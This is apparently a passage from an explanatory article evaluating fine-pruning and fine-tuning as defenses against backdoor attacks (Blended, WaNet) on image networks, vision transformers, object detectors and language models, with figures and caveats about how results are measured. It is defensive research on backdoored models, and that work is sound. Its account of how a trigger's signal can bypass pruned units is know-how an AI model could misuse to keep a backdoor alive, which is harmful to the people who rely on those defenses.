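Fine-pruning and fine-tuning each succeeded 9 times out of 36. In seven of fine-tuning's successes, but only two of fine-pruning's, the network also gave the true class for at least half of the triggered images it had been misclassifying.

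Fine-pruning's best result is on MobileNetV3-Large, a small network designed for phones. It reduced the Blended attack's success rate from 98.76% to 1.46%, while ANP left it at 95.02%. But robust accuracy was only 19.52%, compared with 53.93% for fine-tuning alone.

Fine-pruning seriously damaged two networks attacked with WaNet. Clean accuracy fell from 78.00% to 24.71% on MobileNetV3-Large and from 71.73% to 25.27% on EfficientNet-B3. Pruning should have stopped after a relative loss of 10%, so the damage probably happened during fine-tuning or through a fault in the code. The ASRs after fine-pruning, 9.89% and 7.43%, mean little because the networks misclassify about three out of four clean images.

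EfficientNet-B3 also had low accuracy before any defense, between 56% and 72%, because the researchers trained every design from scratch with a basic recipe. Its results therefore don't show how fine-pruning would perform on a well-trained EfficientNet-B3.

### Transformers and object detectors

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses attention to share information between them. The 2022 supplement includes a small test of one, ViT-B/16, with fine-tuning but not fine-pruning. Fine-tuning lowered the ASR of the Blended attack from 99.72% to 7.24%, but clean accuracy fell from 96.47% to 41.36%. Clean accuracy ended below 50% for five of the six attacks.

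Wu and colleagues suggest that defenses developed for convolutional networks may not suit transformers. But they used the same settings for both, and brief training on clean, correctly labeled images shouldn't destroy a network's accuracy. An unsuitable learning rate is at least as likely to have caused the drop.

Fine-pruning has mostly performed poorly in direct tests on other kinds of model. In tests on vision transformers from February 2026, the ASR was still at least 92.5% after fine-pruning. In tests on object detectors from May 2026, fine-pruning lowered the ASR only as detection performance collapsed. Results from November 2025 were mixed on transformers for tabular data, such as rows of a spreadsheet.

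A detector's ASR is easy to misread without a measure of ordinary detection, because pruning can lower the ASR by making the detector miss objects. Suppose a trigger makes a detector mislabel an object, and pruning leaves a detector that finds only 5 objects in 100. The attack can then succeed on at most 5% of objects, even if the trigger works every time the detector finds one.

For transformers, much depends on how the tester translates the method. A standard transformer has no convolutional layer near its output, so the tester has to choose between several substitutes:

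- **Hidden units in the feed-forward layers.** These are the closest match to channels, but their activation function often outputs small negative numbers, so absolute values are the safer choice for the ranking.
- **Attention heads.** A head mixes information from different patches and has no single activation to average, so the tester needs another measure of how active it is.
- **Dimensions of the signal that passes between blocks.** Removing one affects every later layer that reads it, which may damage the main task quickly.

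Transformers also have a shortcut around each attention and feed-forward layer. Pruning hidden units only in the last block can therefore fail because the trigger's signal can bypass them, as it can when pruning a single convolution in a ResNet-18. A high ASR after such a repair could be due to the choice of units or to a weakness of fine-pruning.

Pruning more of the network isn't a simple solution, because clean language models lost a lot of ability when Xu and colleagues pruned the models' feed-forward layers. But they describe those tests as exploratory and the settings as unfit for deployment, so a carefully tuned repair might do less damage.
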